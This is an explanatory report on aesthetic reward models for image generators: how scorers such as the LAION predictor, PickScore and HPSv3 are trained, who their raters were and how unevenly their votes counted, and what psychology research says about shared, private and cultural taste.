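# Rater Composition and Cultural Bias in Aesthetic Reward Models

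## What is an aesthetic reward model, and what is it used for?

An aesthetic reward model, or scorer, is a computer program that takes an image and returns a number for how good it looks. Developers build one by collecting judgements from human raters and fitting the program so that its scores match those judgements and carry over to new images. The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system adjusts itself to raise a numerical reward. Scorers are now a routine part of text-to-image systems, which generate pictures from written prompts. Companies and researchers use the scores to choose the images a generator learns from, to adjust the generator after that training, to pick which of its outputs to keep, and to rank it against other generators.

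People disagree about what looks good, and some of that disagreement may follow culture, age or training. A scorer still gives each image a single number, so rater composition may bias everything that relies on its scores. Rater composition means the make-up of the rater pool (the people who rated the images) by country, culture, age, gender, education and artistic training, and the share of ratings each subgroup gave.

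### From a rating to a score

The simplest scorer in wide use is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor of 2022, or LAION predictor, from a non-profit that publishes open datasets. In *LAION-Aesthetics*, Schuhmann (2022) describes building it from images that people had rated from 1 to 10. He used about 250,000 photographs from an online photo contest, 176,000 ratings of AI-generated images and 15,000 logos.

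A few hundred thousand ratings are far too few to teach a program from scratch what a face or a sunset is. The predictor therefore uses a pretrained image encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers. In this case the encoder comes from OpenAI's CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023, *Human Preference Score v2*). Both encoders place their lists of numbers in the same space, so the closeness of the two lists measures how well a caption fits a picture.

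The LAION predictor needs only the image half. CLIP turns the image x into 768 numbers, z₁ to z₇₆₈, and the predictor multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

s(x) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₇₆₈z₇₆₈ + b

The code stacks five layers, but with no non-linear step between them, they are equivalent to this one weighted sum. Schuhmann also tried networks with non-linear steps, and some had slightly smaller errors. He kept the linear version because, in his subjective view, it ranked LAION's images best, so the predictor reflects his taste as well as the raters'.

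The weights come from regression. If ȳᵢ is the mean rating of image i, training looks for the weights that make the average squared error as small as possible:

L = (1/N) Σ (s(xᵢ) − ȳᵢ)²

The formula uses only the mean rating, so an image with ratings of 5 and 6 counts the same as an image with ratings of 1 and 10.

Most later scorers rest on choices instead of ratings. One person's 7 may be another's 5, whereas picking the better of two images requires no scale. A rater sees two images, usually made from the same prompt, and chooses one; the result is a preference pair. To get from choices to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that ties the chance of winning to the gap in scores:

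P(x beats y) = σ(s(x) − s(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Two images with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If one image scores 1 point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, its chance is 88%. Training adjusts the network to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(s(winner) − s(loser)).

A Bradley-Terry score has meaning only relative to other scores from the same model, because adding 10 to every score leaves the model's predictions unchanged. A 6.5 from the LAION predictor, by contrast, is on a scale that human raters used. The Bradley-Terry formula also has no term for who is choosing. If 60 out of 100 raters pick x over y, the best fit scores x about 0.4 higher, whether the other 40 clicked carelessly or belong to a group with a different taste.

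### The main scorers

ImageReward is one of four reward models that recur throughout the literature. To build it, Xu, Liu and colleagues (*ImageReward*, 2023) hired raters through an annotation company to rank four to nine images per prompt, then split the rankings into about 137,000 pairs. The model combines the image and prompt using BLIP, an encoder similar in purpose to CLIP.

In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) created PickScore by fine-tuning CLIP (training it further) on 583,747 comparisons. The comparisons came from users of a web app, who typed their own prompts and clicked on the image they liked better.

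The Human Preference Score (HPS) is a series of reward models. Wu and colleagues trained HPS v2 on 798,090 choices by hired raters. For *HPSv3* (2025), Ma, Shui and colleagues collected 1.17 million pairs and replaced CLIP with a vision-language model, a large model that handles pictures and text together. The newest, *HPSv3++* (2026), adds 212,000 pairs of images from a more recent generator.

The Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS) can return a separate score for each of several criteria. In *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained it on 918,315 image pairs that raters had judged on four criteria.

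Older scorers are still in use. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tests ImageReward, PickScore, HPS v2 and HPSv3 as the widely used models. *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) reports a rise in HPS v2 from 28.23 to 30.93 as evidence of a faster generator's success. *Cosmos 3* (2026), on NVIDIA's family of models, gives results on both HPSv3 and the four-year-old LAION predictor.

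There are now private scorers as well as public ones. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes an internal model, built on pairwise preferences, that scores a pool of 600 million training images. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where the public compares AI outputs.

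Some developers score images with a general vision-language model instead of a dedicated scorer. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a version in which the model assigns a probability to each of four score bands between 0 and 100, and the score is the average of the bands weighted by those probabilities. This kind of scorer can be built without collecting any aesthetic ratings, and its aesthetic preferences come from the general model's training.

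### Quality, match and appeal

A generated image can be good in at least three ways. It may be technically sound, with sharp detail and intact hands and faces. It may match the prompt. Or it may be appealing in its composition, colour, light and style. Zhang and colleagues had raters judge each of these separately and then give an overall verdict. In one of their examples, the more attractive picture of a river gets the boats in the prompt wrong.

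Most preference data record only the overall verdict, so the three merge. In an invented example, image A scores 9 for appeal and 4 for match, while image B scores 6 for appeal and 8 for match. A rater who weighs the two equally gets 6.5 for A and 7 for B, and picks B. A rater who gives appeal 70% of the weight gets 7.5 for A and 6.6 for B, and picks A. Either way, the dataset records only the choice, so the scorer ends up with some blend of the raters' weights.

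Raters do not always decide for themselves how much weight each criterion gets. Xu and colleagues instructed raters in writing to give fidelity and harmlessness more weight than the match to the prompt for most tasks. Kirstain and colleagues set no such rule, but they noticed that PickScore often favoured more attractive images than plain CLIP did, and that these were sometimes less faithful to the prompt.

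Su and colleagues measured the effects this blending can have. HPSv3 was 10.2 percentage points better than a general vision-language model at predicting people's choices, but 12.9 points worse at telling correct image descriptions from wrong ones, for instance when counting objects. They attribute this to the fact that the two images in a pair tend to differ in style and flaws as well as content, so a model can predict the winner from looks alone. The comparison is imperfect because they treat Qwen2.5-VL as HPSv3's base model, while Ma and colleagues name the older Qwen2-VL. But Su and colleagues saw the same kind of loss when they fine-tuned a different model.

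Separate labels only partly isolate taste. For *HPSv3++*, raters judged prompt match and aesthetic quality in separate comparisons, but the definition of aesthetic quality included plausible anatomy and freedom from visible AI artefacts. The scorer predicted 88.1% of the judgements about match and 79.1% of those about aesthetics. Lower agreement among raters about aesthetics would produce such a gap, but so could other factors. A single aesthetic score therefore mixes defects with taste. This matters for questions about culture because few people anywhere would accept a hand with six fingers, while a taste for muted colours or flat perspective can easily differ between groups.

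### Where the scores go

Aesthetic filtering comes first in the life of a generator. Developers score a large pool of images, usually from the web, and keep only those above a threshold. LAION began with 2.37 billion images that had English captions, and the published subsets show how steeply the numbers fall:

| Minimum score | Images kept |
|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion |
| 5 | 600 million |
| 6 | 12 million |
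| 6.5 | 625,000 |

Raising the minimum score from 5 to 6 shrinks the pool fiftyfold, and only about one image in 3,800 reaches 6.5. A small change in score near the top can therefore determine whether an image is in the training set. The first version of Stable Diffusion, the open image generator, was trained on the subset with scores of 5 or more. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers commonly treat 6.5 as the threshold for a high-quality image.

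Aesthetic filtering is still in use. *BlendFusion* (2026) includes an optional step that filters synthetic images with the LAION predictor. *Mage-Flow* (2026) uses a scorer called Aesthetic-V2.5 and raises the minimum score from 4.5 in the first training stage to 6.5 in the last. Its generator therefore starts training on a broad range of images and finishes on a narrow, high-scoring one.

Once a generator exists, the cheapest way to use a scorer is best-of-n selection: make n images for a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues tried it with n = 100, varying the random starting point and adding stock phrases such as "award-winning" to the prompt. Human judges preferred PickScore's selection to an ordinary output of the generator 71.4% of the time, and to the LAION-type aesthetic predictor's selection 85.1% of the time. (The judges were friends and colleagues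 of the researchers.)

Choosing the highest-scoring image from a batch also magnifies a reward model's small preferences. Suppose a generator makes two styles of image equally often, and the scores for each style follow a bell curve, with one style averaging half a standard deviation lower. In a batch with one image of each style, the favoured style gets the top score 64% of the time. With fifty of each, it gets the top score about 78% of the time.

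Fine-tuning makes the change permanent. The developer adjusts the generator itself so as to maximise

average score − β × (distance from the original generator)

where β sets how strongly the second term holds the generator back from drifting. Ban and colleagues fine-tuned the open generator FLUX.2-dev with their Arena scorer plus separate checks on prompt match and known faults, and its rating on Arena's public leaderboard rose by 69 points. When they optimised the Arena scorer or PickScore alone, the score kept climbing while actual quality levelled off and then fell. They also saw generators drift towards photorealism even where the prompt asked for a cartoon, and added a check that cancels the reward when this happens. A scorer's leaning can thus become a generator's house style.

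A related method, noise optimisation, leaves the generator alone. Most current image generators start from random noise and turn it into a picture. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, describe how a developer can adjust that starting noise ε, step by step, in whatever direction raises the score R of the finished image G(ε, p) for the prompt p:

ε* = arg max R(G(ε, p), p)

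Finally, researchers use reward models to evaluate generators. They run several generators on the same prompts, average each one's scores and rank them. Kirstain and colleagues compared such rankings with rankings based on real users' choices and found a correlation of 0.79 for PickScore, 0.67 for the first HPS, 0.49 for ImageReward and 0.31 for CLIP. PickScore had an advantage because the choices came from the same web app as its training data.

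Public leaderboards such as Arena and Artificial Analysis use people's direct votes instead of a scorer, but those voters are still a rater pool. For FLUX.2-dev, Arena votes were used both to train the scorer and to measure the 69-point improvement. The improvement is therefore good evidence that the method pleases Arena's voters, but weaker evidence that it pleases other people.

### Why it matters whose ratings they were

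Using one scorer to filter images can affect how later scorers are trained. When Ma and colleagues gathered real photographs for HPSv3's training data, they scored the candidates with an aesthetic predictor and kept the top 10% in each category, 57,759 images in all. The predictor's scores therefore helped determine which photographs HPSv3's raters saw.

Taste varies a lot even within one pool of trained raters. Two of Xu and colleagues' raters agreed on only about 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) describes HPS and PickScore as population-level signals that may rank the same images differently because they come from different datasets. The aesthetic predictor did no better than chance at predicting the web-app users' choices, scoring 56.8% under a measure that gives credit for ties. Some of that failure is unrelated to taste, because the users also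 cared whether images matched their prompts, and the predictor doesn't take the prompt as input.

According to Taylor and colleagues, the LAION predictor's scores mainly represent English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts. They found that it scores realistic pictures by western and Japanese artists highest. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that several scorers give different scores to images that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. The raters could be the cause of such patterns, but so could the image encoder, the choice of images or the wording of the prompts. A difference in scores is a rater-driven skew only if it would change if other people had rated the same images, and scores alone cannot establish that.

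## Who rated the images?

The LAION predictor was trained on ratings from members of an English-language photo contest site and about 300 AI enthusiasts. Most later scoring models were trained on judgments from people who use image generators or from hired annotators. HPSv3 reports its annotators' gender and age but not their country, which matters most for questions about culture.

Taylor and colleagues pieced together the LAION predictor's rater pools from papers, code pages, data files and a video. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) lists rater counts for the preference datasets alongside those for its own new dataset, PAMELA. In the table, "not stated" means the builders' description leaves the detail out. A dash means neither of these two sources gives it, though the builders may have reported it elsewhere.

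| Rater pool (scorer) | Raters | Recruitment | Country or language | Age and gender | Training | Ratings per image | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA (LAION predictor) | about 25,000 | members of a contest site | English-language site | — | photographers | 210 | score from 1 to 10 in a themed contest |
| Simulacra (LAION predictor) | 294 | volunteers on Discord | US and Europe, by assumption | no survey | mostly AI developers and enthusiasts | 1.2 | score from 1 to 10 |
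| LAION-Logos (LAION predictor) | 18 | LAION volunteers | not stated | not stated | not stated | 1.5 | two scores: professionalism and preference |
| Pick-a-Pic (PickScore) | about 5,000 | users of a web app | — | — | — | about 2 | which image do you like better? |
| ImageRewardDB (ImageReward) | — | annotation company | — | — | mostly university graduates | 1 | rank four to nine images |
| HPD v2 (HPS v2) | 57 | hired | — | — | — | 2 or 10 (sources differ) | which image is better? |
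| MHP (MPS) | "crowd" | — | — | — | — | about 2 | which is better on each of four criteria? |
| HPDv3, new pairs (HPSv3) | not stated | entry test | not stated | 56% female, 89% aged 18 to 40 | mixed occupations | 9 to 19 per pair | which do you prefer, all things considered? |
| PAMELA | 205 | online rating platform | nationality recorded | recorded | — | 15 | aesthetic quality, from bad to excellent |

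### The LAION predictor's three sources

The largest source is AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis). In 2012, computer vision researchers scraped 255,530 photographs and their votes from dpchallenge.com. Members of this site enter photographs in themed contests and vote on the entries, so the raters and the photographers come from the same community. Neither group consented to the use of their work or votes.

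Evidence on where AVA's voters lived is indirect. Buschek and Thorp, in *Models All The Way Down*, looked up the 50 most active reviewers on the site's leaderboard, who had together submitted more than 7.5 million reviews. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95% were in the US, Canada or Europe, and most were middle-aged enthusiasts from small American cities. However, the leaderboard covers the site's reviewers in general, not specifically the people whose votes went into AVA. Taylor and colleagues add that less than a third of the world's population used the internet between 2002 and 2012, when members cast these votes. This also suggests that the voters were geographically unrepresentative, though the same argument would apply to almost any website of the period.

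AVA's voters also answered a different question from the one the predictor is meant to answer. Schuhmann presents its output as an estimate of how people would answer "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" Members of dpchallenge.com judged how well a photograph did in a contest on a theme, such as skyscapes. Contests on unpleasant themes, such as fear, drew lower scores, according to the AVA paper. A 5 in one contest is therefore not equivalent to a 5 in another, but the predictor's training data put them on one scale.

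The second source is Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, by John David Pressman, then a researcher at Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. He shared a bot in AI-art communities on the chat platform Discord, where volunteers used it to generate and rate images. On its code page, *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions Bot*, he says the bot is meant to collect data to guide AI images "into better satisfying human preferences".

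According to Taylor and colleagues, only 294 people rated 146,372 images, and the 50 most active gave 87.4% of the ratings. That is an average of about 3,000 ratings for each of those 50 people and about 90 for each of the others.

Pressman warns in the dataset's documentation, which Taylor and colleagues quote, that "the aesthetic preferences recorded are not universal among humanity". He describes the participants as largely WEIRD, a psychology term for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. He had not surveyed them and assumed that most lived in the US and Europe. Because many were AI developers and enthusiasts, he expected their feedback to "lean STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric".

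The third source is LAION-Logos, which Schuhmann collected to make the predictor work better on images containing text. He announced 15,000 logos, but Taylor and colleagues, who found the published data through an unlisted video, counted 26,730. Eighteen volunteers rated them, and only their account names are known.

The raw file, *aesthetic logo ratings*, has two scores from each rater, one for how professional the design looks and one for how much the rater likes it. These can differ widely. For example, one rater gave a shop's logo 8 for professionalism and 2 for preference. Schuhmann's announcement mentions only "aesthetic ratings", not which score he used. One account rated all 100 logos in the file's online preview and was often the only rater, though these first 100 rows may not be typical of the rest.

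The file also contains scores of −1, which lie outside the scale and have no explanation. They probably mark images that a rater could not or would not judge. The published averages include them, so a logo with preference scores of −1, 3, 4 and −1 has an average of 1.25. If Schuhmann trained the predictor on these averages, it learned to score skipped logos as if raters had found them extremely ugly.

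The first version of the predictor learned from only 5,000 Simulacra ratings, and LAION used it to select sets of 8 million and 120 million images. When a developer later rebuilt the second version on a larger CLIP encoder, he used the same three datasets, as LAION reported, and therefore the same raters. LAION called the data limited and asked volunteers of Stable Horde, a free service for generating images with Stable Diffusion, for new ratings. That would have added more raters, but they too would have been people with an interest in AI images. As of January 2026, LAION had not released a new aesthetic model.

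### How much one vote weighed

Schuhmann put each dataset into the training data once, because this looked best to his "subjective taste". He could have repeated the smaller datasets or given more weight to images with many votes, but he did neither. Each image therefore supplies one training target, its average rating, whether 200 people rated it or one. Within that average, a single vote has the weight

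1 / (number of votes on the image)

AVA photographs have an average of 210.1 votes each and Simulacra images have 1.2, so one Simulacra vote weighed about as much as 175 AVA votes (210.1 / 1.2).

A change of mind shows the difference. If an AVA voter raises a score from 3 to 8, the photograph's average goes up by about 0.02. If a Simulacra rater does the same, the target usually goes up by the full 5 points, because at least 80% of Simulacra's images had only one rating. (There were about 29,000 more ratings than images, so at most 29,000 images can have had two or more.)

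Multiplying images by average votes gives each pool's share of the votes, which can be set against its share of the training targets:

| Source | Raters | Share of all votes | Share of training targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | about 25,000 | 99.6% | 60% |
| Simulacra | 294 | 0.3% | 34% |
| LAION-Logos | 18 | 0.1% | 6% |

About 312 people determined 40% of the predictor's training targets, although they gave less than 0.5% of the ratings. In Simulacra, which supplied 34% of the targets, the 50 most active raters gave 87.4% of the ratings. If their ratings were spread evenly over the images, these 50 people determined about 30% of all the targets (0.874 × 34%).

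The result hardly depends on the assumption of an even spread. The other 244 raters gave about 22,000 ratings. They would have had the most influence if each of those ratings had gone to an image that nobody else rated. They would then have set 15% of Simulacra's targets, and the 50 would still have set 29% of the total. If the 244 raters' ratings had all gone to a few images, the 50 would have set close to 34%.

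It is also unclear whether Schuhmann trained the predictor on each rating separately or on one average per image. He describes the Simulacra data as 176,000 "image - rating pairs", which is the number of ratings, not images, so he may have used each rating as a separate target. IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, a reimplementation of the predictor, calls the target "avg_rating", which fits one average per image better. Separate targets would raise the share of the 50 to about 34%. On any of these readings, roughly a third of the predictor's training targets came from a few dozen people.

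If the images had been weighted by votes, Simulacra would have counted for 0.3% of the total, and the predictor would have learned almost nothing from people's opinions of AI-generated images, which many developers now use it to score. Counting each image once is less of a problem than having one opinion per image from so few people.

For the dataset described in *What makes an image beautiful* (2026), the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona and its partners collected 100 ratings for each of 10,426 nature scenes from about 10,000 people. That averages about 100 ratings per person, a wider spread than in Simulacra, where the most active raters gave 3,000.

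### App users and hired annotators

The preference datasets that followed drew on two kinds of people. Pick-a-Pic's raters were self-selected users of its web app. They wrote their own prompts, so they chose the subjects of the images as well as the winners. Maerten and colleagues put the number of users at about 5,000 for version 2, which has more than a million choices, or some 200 per user. The data include user IDs, so anyone can measure how unevenly users contributed, but the IDs don't show a user's country or age.

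The first HPS was similarly based on choices by 2,659 users of an image generator. HPS v2 instead used 57 hired raters, who made 798,090 choices, or about 14,000 each. About as many people dominate Simulacra, but each HPS v2 rater contributed several times as much as each of them.

It is less clear how many of the 57 raters judged each image. Maerten and colleagues list about two ratings per image, while Ma and colleagues, who built HPSv3, list ten people per image for the same dataset. If ten people did judge each image, each person's workload would be higher still.

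According to Caldas Vianna's *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste* (2023), most of the raters the annotation company supplied for ImageReward had university degrees. Maerten and colleagues label these raters "expert", which here may mean experienced in annotation rather than trained in art. They label the MPS raters only "crowd" and give no number.

Hiring raters avoids one of Simulacra's problems, because paid annotators need not be interested in AI art or use Discord. But an employer or agency then chooses the raters, and may recruit them all in one place. Caldas Vianna argues that both approaches reproduce the taste of people with a particular kind of education and access to technology. He calls for ratings from the Global South, from marginalised cultures and from people who do not use image generators or even computers. His evidence is thin, consisting of Pressman's warning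 and the degrees held by ImageReward's raters. It is enough to show that neither group of raters was a cross-section of the public, but not which images a cross-section would have chosen.

### How diverse was HPSv3's team?

Ma and colleagues published more about their annotators than most, and they call them a "well-balanced and diverse group". That description fits the gender split, which was 56.13% women and 43.87% men, but not the age range. People between 18 and 40 made up 88.95% of the team, so at most 11.05% were over 40. The largest age band, 21 to 30, made up 38.65%.

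The occupations sound varied (college students, freelancers, artists, teachers and engineers), but Ma and colleagues do not report the share of each. They also omit the number of annotators, their countries of origin and languages, and how many judgements each group made. Even in a team split evenly between men and women, one group can make most of the judgements, and Simulacra shows how uneven contributions can be.

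Several of the developers' institutions are in Hong Kong and Shanghai, and the English instructions to annotators read like a translation, with "chipping" among the things to consider. These details hint at where the annotators lived but don't establish it. Leaving out their location is a serious omission because a team drawn from one city and a team drawn from twenty countries could have identical figures for gender and age.

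Ma and colleagues see the team's youth as an advantage because, they say, it makes the team familiar with current fashion trends. They conclude that the annotations "capture the preferences of fashion-conscious consumers". That is a reasonable aim for a commercial product, but it is much narrower than "human preference", which is what the score is called.

The entry test narrowed the pool further. Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs of images. Each applicant then judged 20 of those pairs, chosen at random, and had to match the artists on at least 16. Someone who clicks at random passes such a test less than 1% of the time, so it is good at keeping out careless people. It is also good at keeping out careful people with different taste. By the binomial formula, which gives the chance of a certain number of successes in 20 independent tries, the pass rates are:

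| How often the applicant agrees with the artists | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% (random clicking) | 0.6% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

An applicant who honestly disagrees with the artists on three pairs out of ten will probably be rejected. Who the artists were and what tradition they trained in therefore matter as much as who the annotators were, but Ma and colleagues report only the artists' profession.

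Ma and colleagues report that annotators agreed 76.5% of the time on average, compared with 59.9% for HPD v2, and they take the increase as a sign of better data. Better data may well explain some of it, but people who have all passed a test of agreement with the same artists will agree with each other more often, whatever the quality of their work. The images also differ, since the new dataset pairs professional photographs with the output of weak generators, which makes the better image easy to pick.

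The instructions asked annotators to choose the image they preferred after weighing detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities, not just how well it matched the text. Yet in two sample records, Ma and colleagues describe the votes as attempts to identify which image was synthetic. That may be loose wording, or some annotators may have had a different task. In the same records, annotators took an average of about 10 seconds to judge one pair and 6 seconds to judge the other, with the fastest answers taking around one second.

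Even a complete profile of this team would cover less than half of HPSv3's training data. The rest comes from other pools:

| Source of training pairs | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New comparisons by the HPSv3 team | 652,000 | 43% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 350,000 | 23% |
| HPD v2 | 250,000 | 16% |
| Midjourney users' choices | 150,000 | 10% |
| ImageRewardDB | 120,000 | 8% |

The gender and age figures describe only the first row. About a third of the pairs come from people using an image generator for their own purposes, either in the Pick-a-Pic app or on the Discord server of Midjourney, a commercial generator. Ma and colleagues trained a filtering model on a hand-picked set of examples and used it to decide which of the older HPD v2 judgements to keep. A choice by one of HPD v2's 57 raters was therefore more likely to be kept if it fitted the filtering model's newer standard.

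Another group of raters influenced HPSv3 through the aesthetic predictor that selected its real photographs. Ma and colleagues trained this predictor on 20,000 annotated images because they found that LAION's was strongly biased toward oil paintings. They do not describe the annotators.

### The newest scorers

PAMELA is the exception among recent datasets because it was built to study differences between raters. Maerten and colleagues recruited 205 people through Mabyduck, an online platform for rating media, which also recorded each person's age, gender and nationality. The raters saw one image at a time and rated its aesthetic quality on a slider from "bad" to "excellent". Each of the 5,077 images got 15 ratings, and each person rated about 365 images.

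The pool is smaller than Simulacra's 294, but it is far better documented, and no single person sets the score of an image. Maerten and colleagues trained their scorer on this pool's ratings and on two older datasets with rater profiles, one of artworks (552 raters) and one of photographs (438 raters), for a total of nearly 1,200 people. Researchers can use such data to compare how different groups rate the same image, but Maerten and colleagues list none of the datasets behind PickScore, ImageReward, HPS v2 and MPS as having user-level labels.

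Ban and colleagues' scorer uses about 5 million votes from Arena, far more than PAMELA's roughly 70,000 judgements. A large number of votes reduces the influence of any one person, but it does not make the voters representative of people beyond the site's visitors. AVA had about 54 million votes, yet according to the best available evidence, its most active reviewers were overwhelmingly in North America and Europe.

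## How far do aesthetic judgements depend on culture, age and training?

Rater composition affects how a scorer ranks images only if different groups of raters rank them differently. Suppose all raters score the same images. If women give every image half a point more than men do, adding women to the pool will raise the average scores but not change the ranking. If women prefer one kind of image and men another, which is called a group-by-image effect, the ranking depends on the proportion of women and men.

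People's tastes differ a great deal, mostly in ways that age and gender don't explain. Among the traits researchers recorded, interest and experience in art have the clearest effect. The evidence on culture is mixed. Raters in Japan and China ranked a set of Western-style paintings much as a group of online raters, many of them British, did. American and Chinese raters disagreed sharply about pictures of food and clothes, but researchers had chosen those pictures because the two cultures might disagree about them.

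### Shared and private taste

Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, defines shared taste as the standards that make two judges agree to some extent, and private taste as one judge's standards that lead to repeatable disagreement with the shared ones. "Repeatable" matters because a person who gives a face 3 one week and 6 the next is being inconsistent, which is not the same as having unusual taste. To tell the two apart, people have to rate the same images at least twice. A statistical model then splits each rating into parts:

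rating = overall mean + image + rater + (rater × image) + error

The image part is how much everyone likes the image, and the rater part is how generous the person is. The rater × image part is how much more or less this person likes this image than those two facts would predict. Hönekopp's "beholder index" is the private share of the stable variation, where V stands for variance:

private share = V(rater × image) / [V(rater × image) + V(image)]

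He also calculated a version that counts how generously each person rates overall as private taste, since someone who gives low ratings may dislike the faces or may use the scale differently. Across three experiments with varied faces and judges, private taste was about as strong as shared taste. An online test with over 35,000 visitors gave a similar estimate of roughly 50% agreement, according to Medical News Today.

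Many earlier researchers had concluded that people largely agree about which faces are attractive. Hönekopp attributes this conclusion to a misreading of Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how reliable an average rating is. With enough judges, an average is reliable even if the judges barely agree. For example, 80 people whose ratings correlate at only 0.10 produce an alpha of 0.90. For the same reason, stable average ratings in a large image dataset are not proof of common taste.

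For abstract art, private taste is much stronger. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, asked 95 women to rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces, and to do it again a week later. Half followed their own taste, and their ratings varied as follows:

| Source of variation | Abstract art | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Image (shared taste) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
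| Rater × image (private taste) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Rater (generosity) | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Error and differences between sessions | 24.4% | 19.7% |

By Hönekopp's index, the share of private taste was 74% for art and 36% for faces. The raters were all women aged 19 to 33, and most were psychology undergraduates in Vienna, so differences in age, gender and education can explain very little of this private taste. Two women's ratings of the artworks typically correlated at only about 0.2, but the average ratings still had an alpha of 0.92.

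The other half of the women were told to ignore their own taste and judge how much people in general would like each picture. The private share fell only to 68% for art and 27% for faces. Asking raters to judge what the public would like therefore does little to remove their own taste, at least for abstract art.

*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) found that people agreed strongly about images of faces and natural landscapes but less about paintings and architecture. People were about equally consistent with their own earlier judgements on all four, so carelessness does not explain the extra disagreement about paintings.

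Landscapes do not always produce more agreement than art, however. In *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset from Japan and China, the same people rated artworks, fashion images and landscapes. Agreement between raters, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.24 for art, 0.19 for fashion and 0.23 for landscapes. A person's own repeat ratings correlated at 0.57 to 0.59. The gap is wide, although the two measures aren't quite comparable, because the first treats differences in how generously people score as disagreement and the second does not.

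Experience may shape private taste. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) cites earlier research in which experience influenced people's taste in faces more than genes did. Mind Hacks' *Social influences on the beautiful face* (2008) describes research in which family members and friends were more likely to agree on whether a face is attractive. The review *Facial attractiveness*, drawing on Hönekopp, reports that private taste counts for more when the judges are ethnically mixed. If people who share experiences come to share tastes, some of what looks like private taste in a mixed pool is a difference between groups.

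### Portraits in East Asia and America

The best-known comparison of East Asian and American taste, *Culture and aesthetic preference* (Masuda et al., 2008), is about how much background a picture should have. It builds on earlier evidence that East Asians pay more attention to context than Westerners do. Its three studies covered traditional art in museums, the landscapes people drew and the portrait photographs they took, and which portraits people preferred.

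According to Gonzalez, one of the co-authors, Japanese participants taking a portrait zoomed out to show the model in a setting, while Americans zoomed in on the face. The textbook chapter *Culture and Vision* reports the same contrast between Americans and participants from China, Japan, Korea and Taiwan. Americans also liked pictures that left out the context more than Japanese participants did.

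Only the third study measured people's judgements of finished pictures, which are what a scorer learns from. But the difference could affect a scorer, because it concerns which of two portraits is better rather than how high to rate portraits in general. A pool of American raters would tend to reward a tight crop, and no one could tell from the resulting scores that this was an American preference.

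Some preferences seem to be widespread. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2018) cites earlier studies in which people preferred symmetrical faces regardless of ethnicity and cultural background. People also generally liked landscapes with open views, water and signs of human use. The institute suggests that preferences for art and architecture don't converge in this way because the features of artworks and buildings have no clear relevance to most people's lives.

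### Training, age and gender

The datasets PARA (photographs) and LAPIS (artworks) include rater profiles, so researchers can examine training, age and gender more closely.

*Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment with Rich Attributes* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes PARA, a dataset of 31,220 photographs rated by 438 people, with about 26 ratings per photograph. The researchers recorded each rater's age, gender, education, personality, and experience in art and photography, but not nationality. They chose raters for diversity in most of these traits, but all the raters had at least six months' experience of annotation work, unlike most of the public.

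Yang and colleagues then tested whether information about a person's background helps a model predict that person's ratings. Without this information, predicted and actual ratings had a rank correlation of 0.681. Adding photography experience raised the correlation to 0.683, art experience to 0.685 and personality to 0.691. They report no such test for age, gender or education.

Even these small gains may not reflect differences in taste. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026) points out that Yang and colleagues pooled all the test raters when calculating correlations. A model can improve a pooled correlation by raising or lowering all of one person's predicted scores, regardless of the image. For example, if people with art experience tend to give higher scores, giving the model that information would improve the correlation even if they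 preferred the same images as everyone else.

Maerten, Chen and colleagues (2025) recruited 552 people through Prolific, a British platform for online studies, to rate the 11,723 artworks in *LAPIS*. Each artwork received an average of 24 ratings. The raters were mostly young, and many were British. They stated their age, gender, nationality and education, and answered a questionnaire about their interest in art.

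People who were more interested in art tended to give higher ratings overall, with a correlation of 0.35 between art interest and a person's average rating. Differences between groups also depended on the image. When Maerten and colleagues divided the raters into "novices" and "experts", the novices consistently rated abstract works lower than figurative ones, while the experts did so to a lesser degree. A pool of novices would therefore place abstract art further below figurative art than a pool of experts would.

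Maerten and colleagues defined experts by splitting the pool at the median, mainly by interest in art and secondarily by how many of the images people recognised. Half of any pool would count as expert under this rule, even a pool with no painters, so the term is too strong. The result shows the effect of interest in art, and trained artists could differ from the public more, less or in another direction. XPASS-Vis has too few raters with formal education in the fields they judged to settle this.

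None of the other traits in LAPIS was strongly associated with differences in scores. This suggests that groups differ little in how generously they score, but it is weaker evidence that they rank paintings alike, since two nationalities could have the same average rating and still prefer different paintings.

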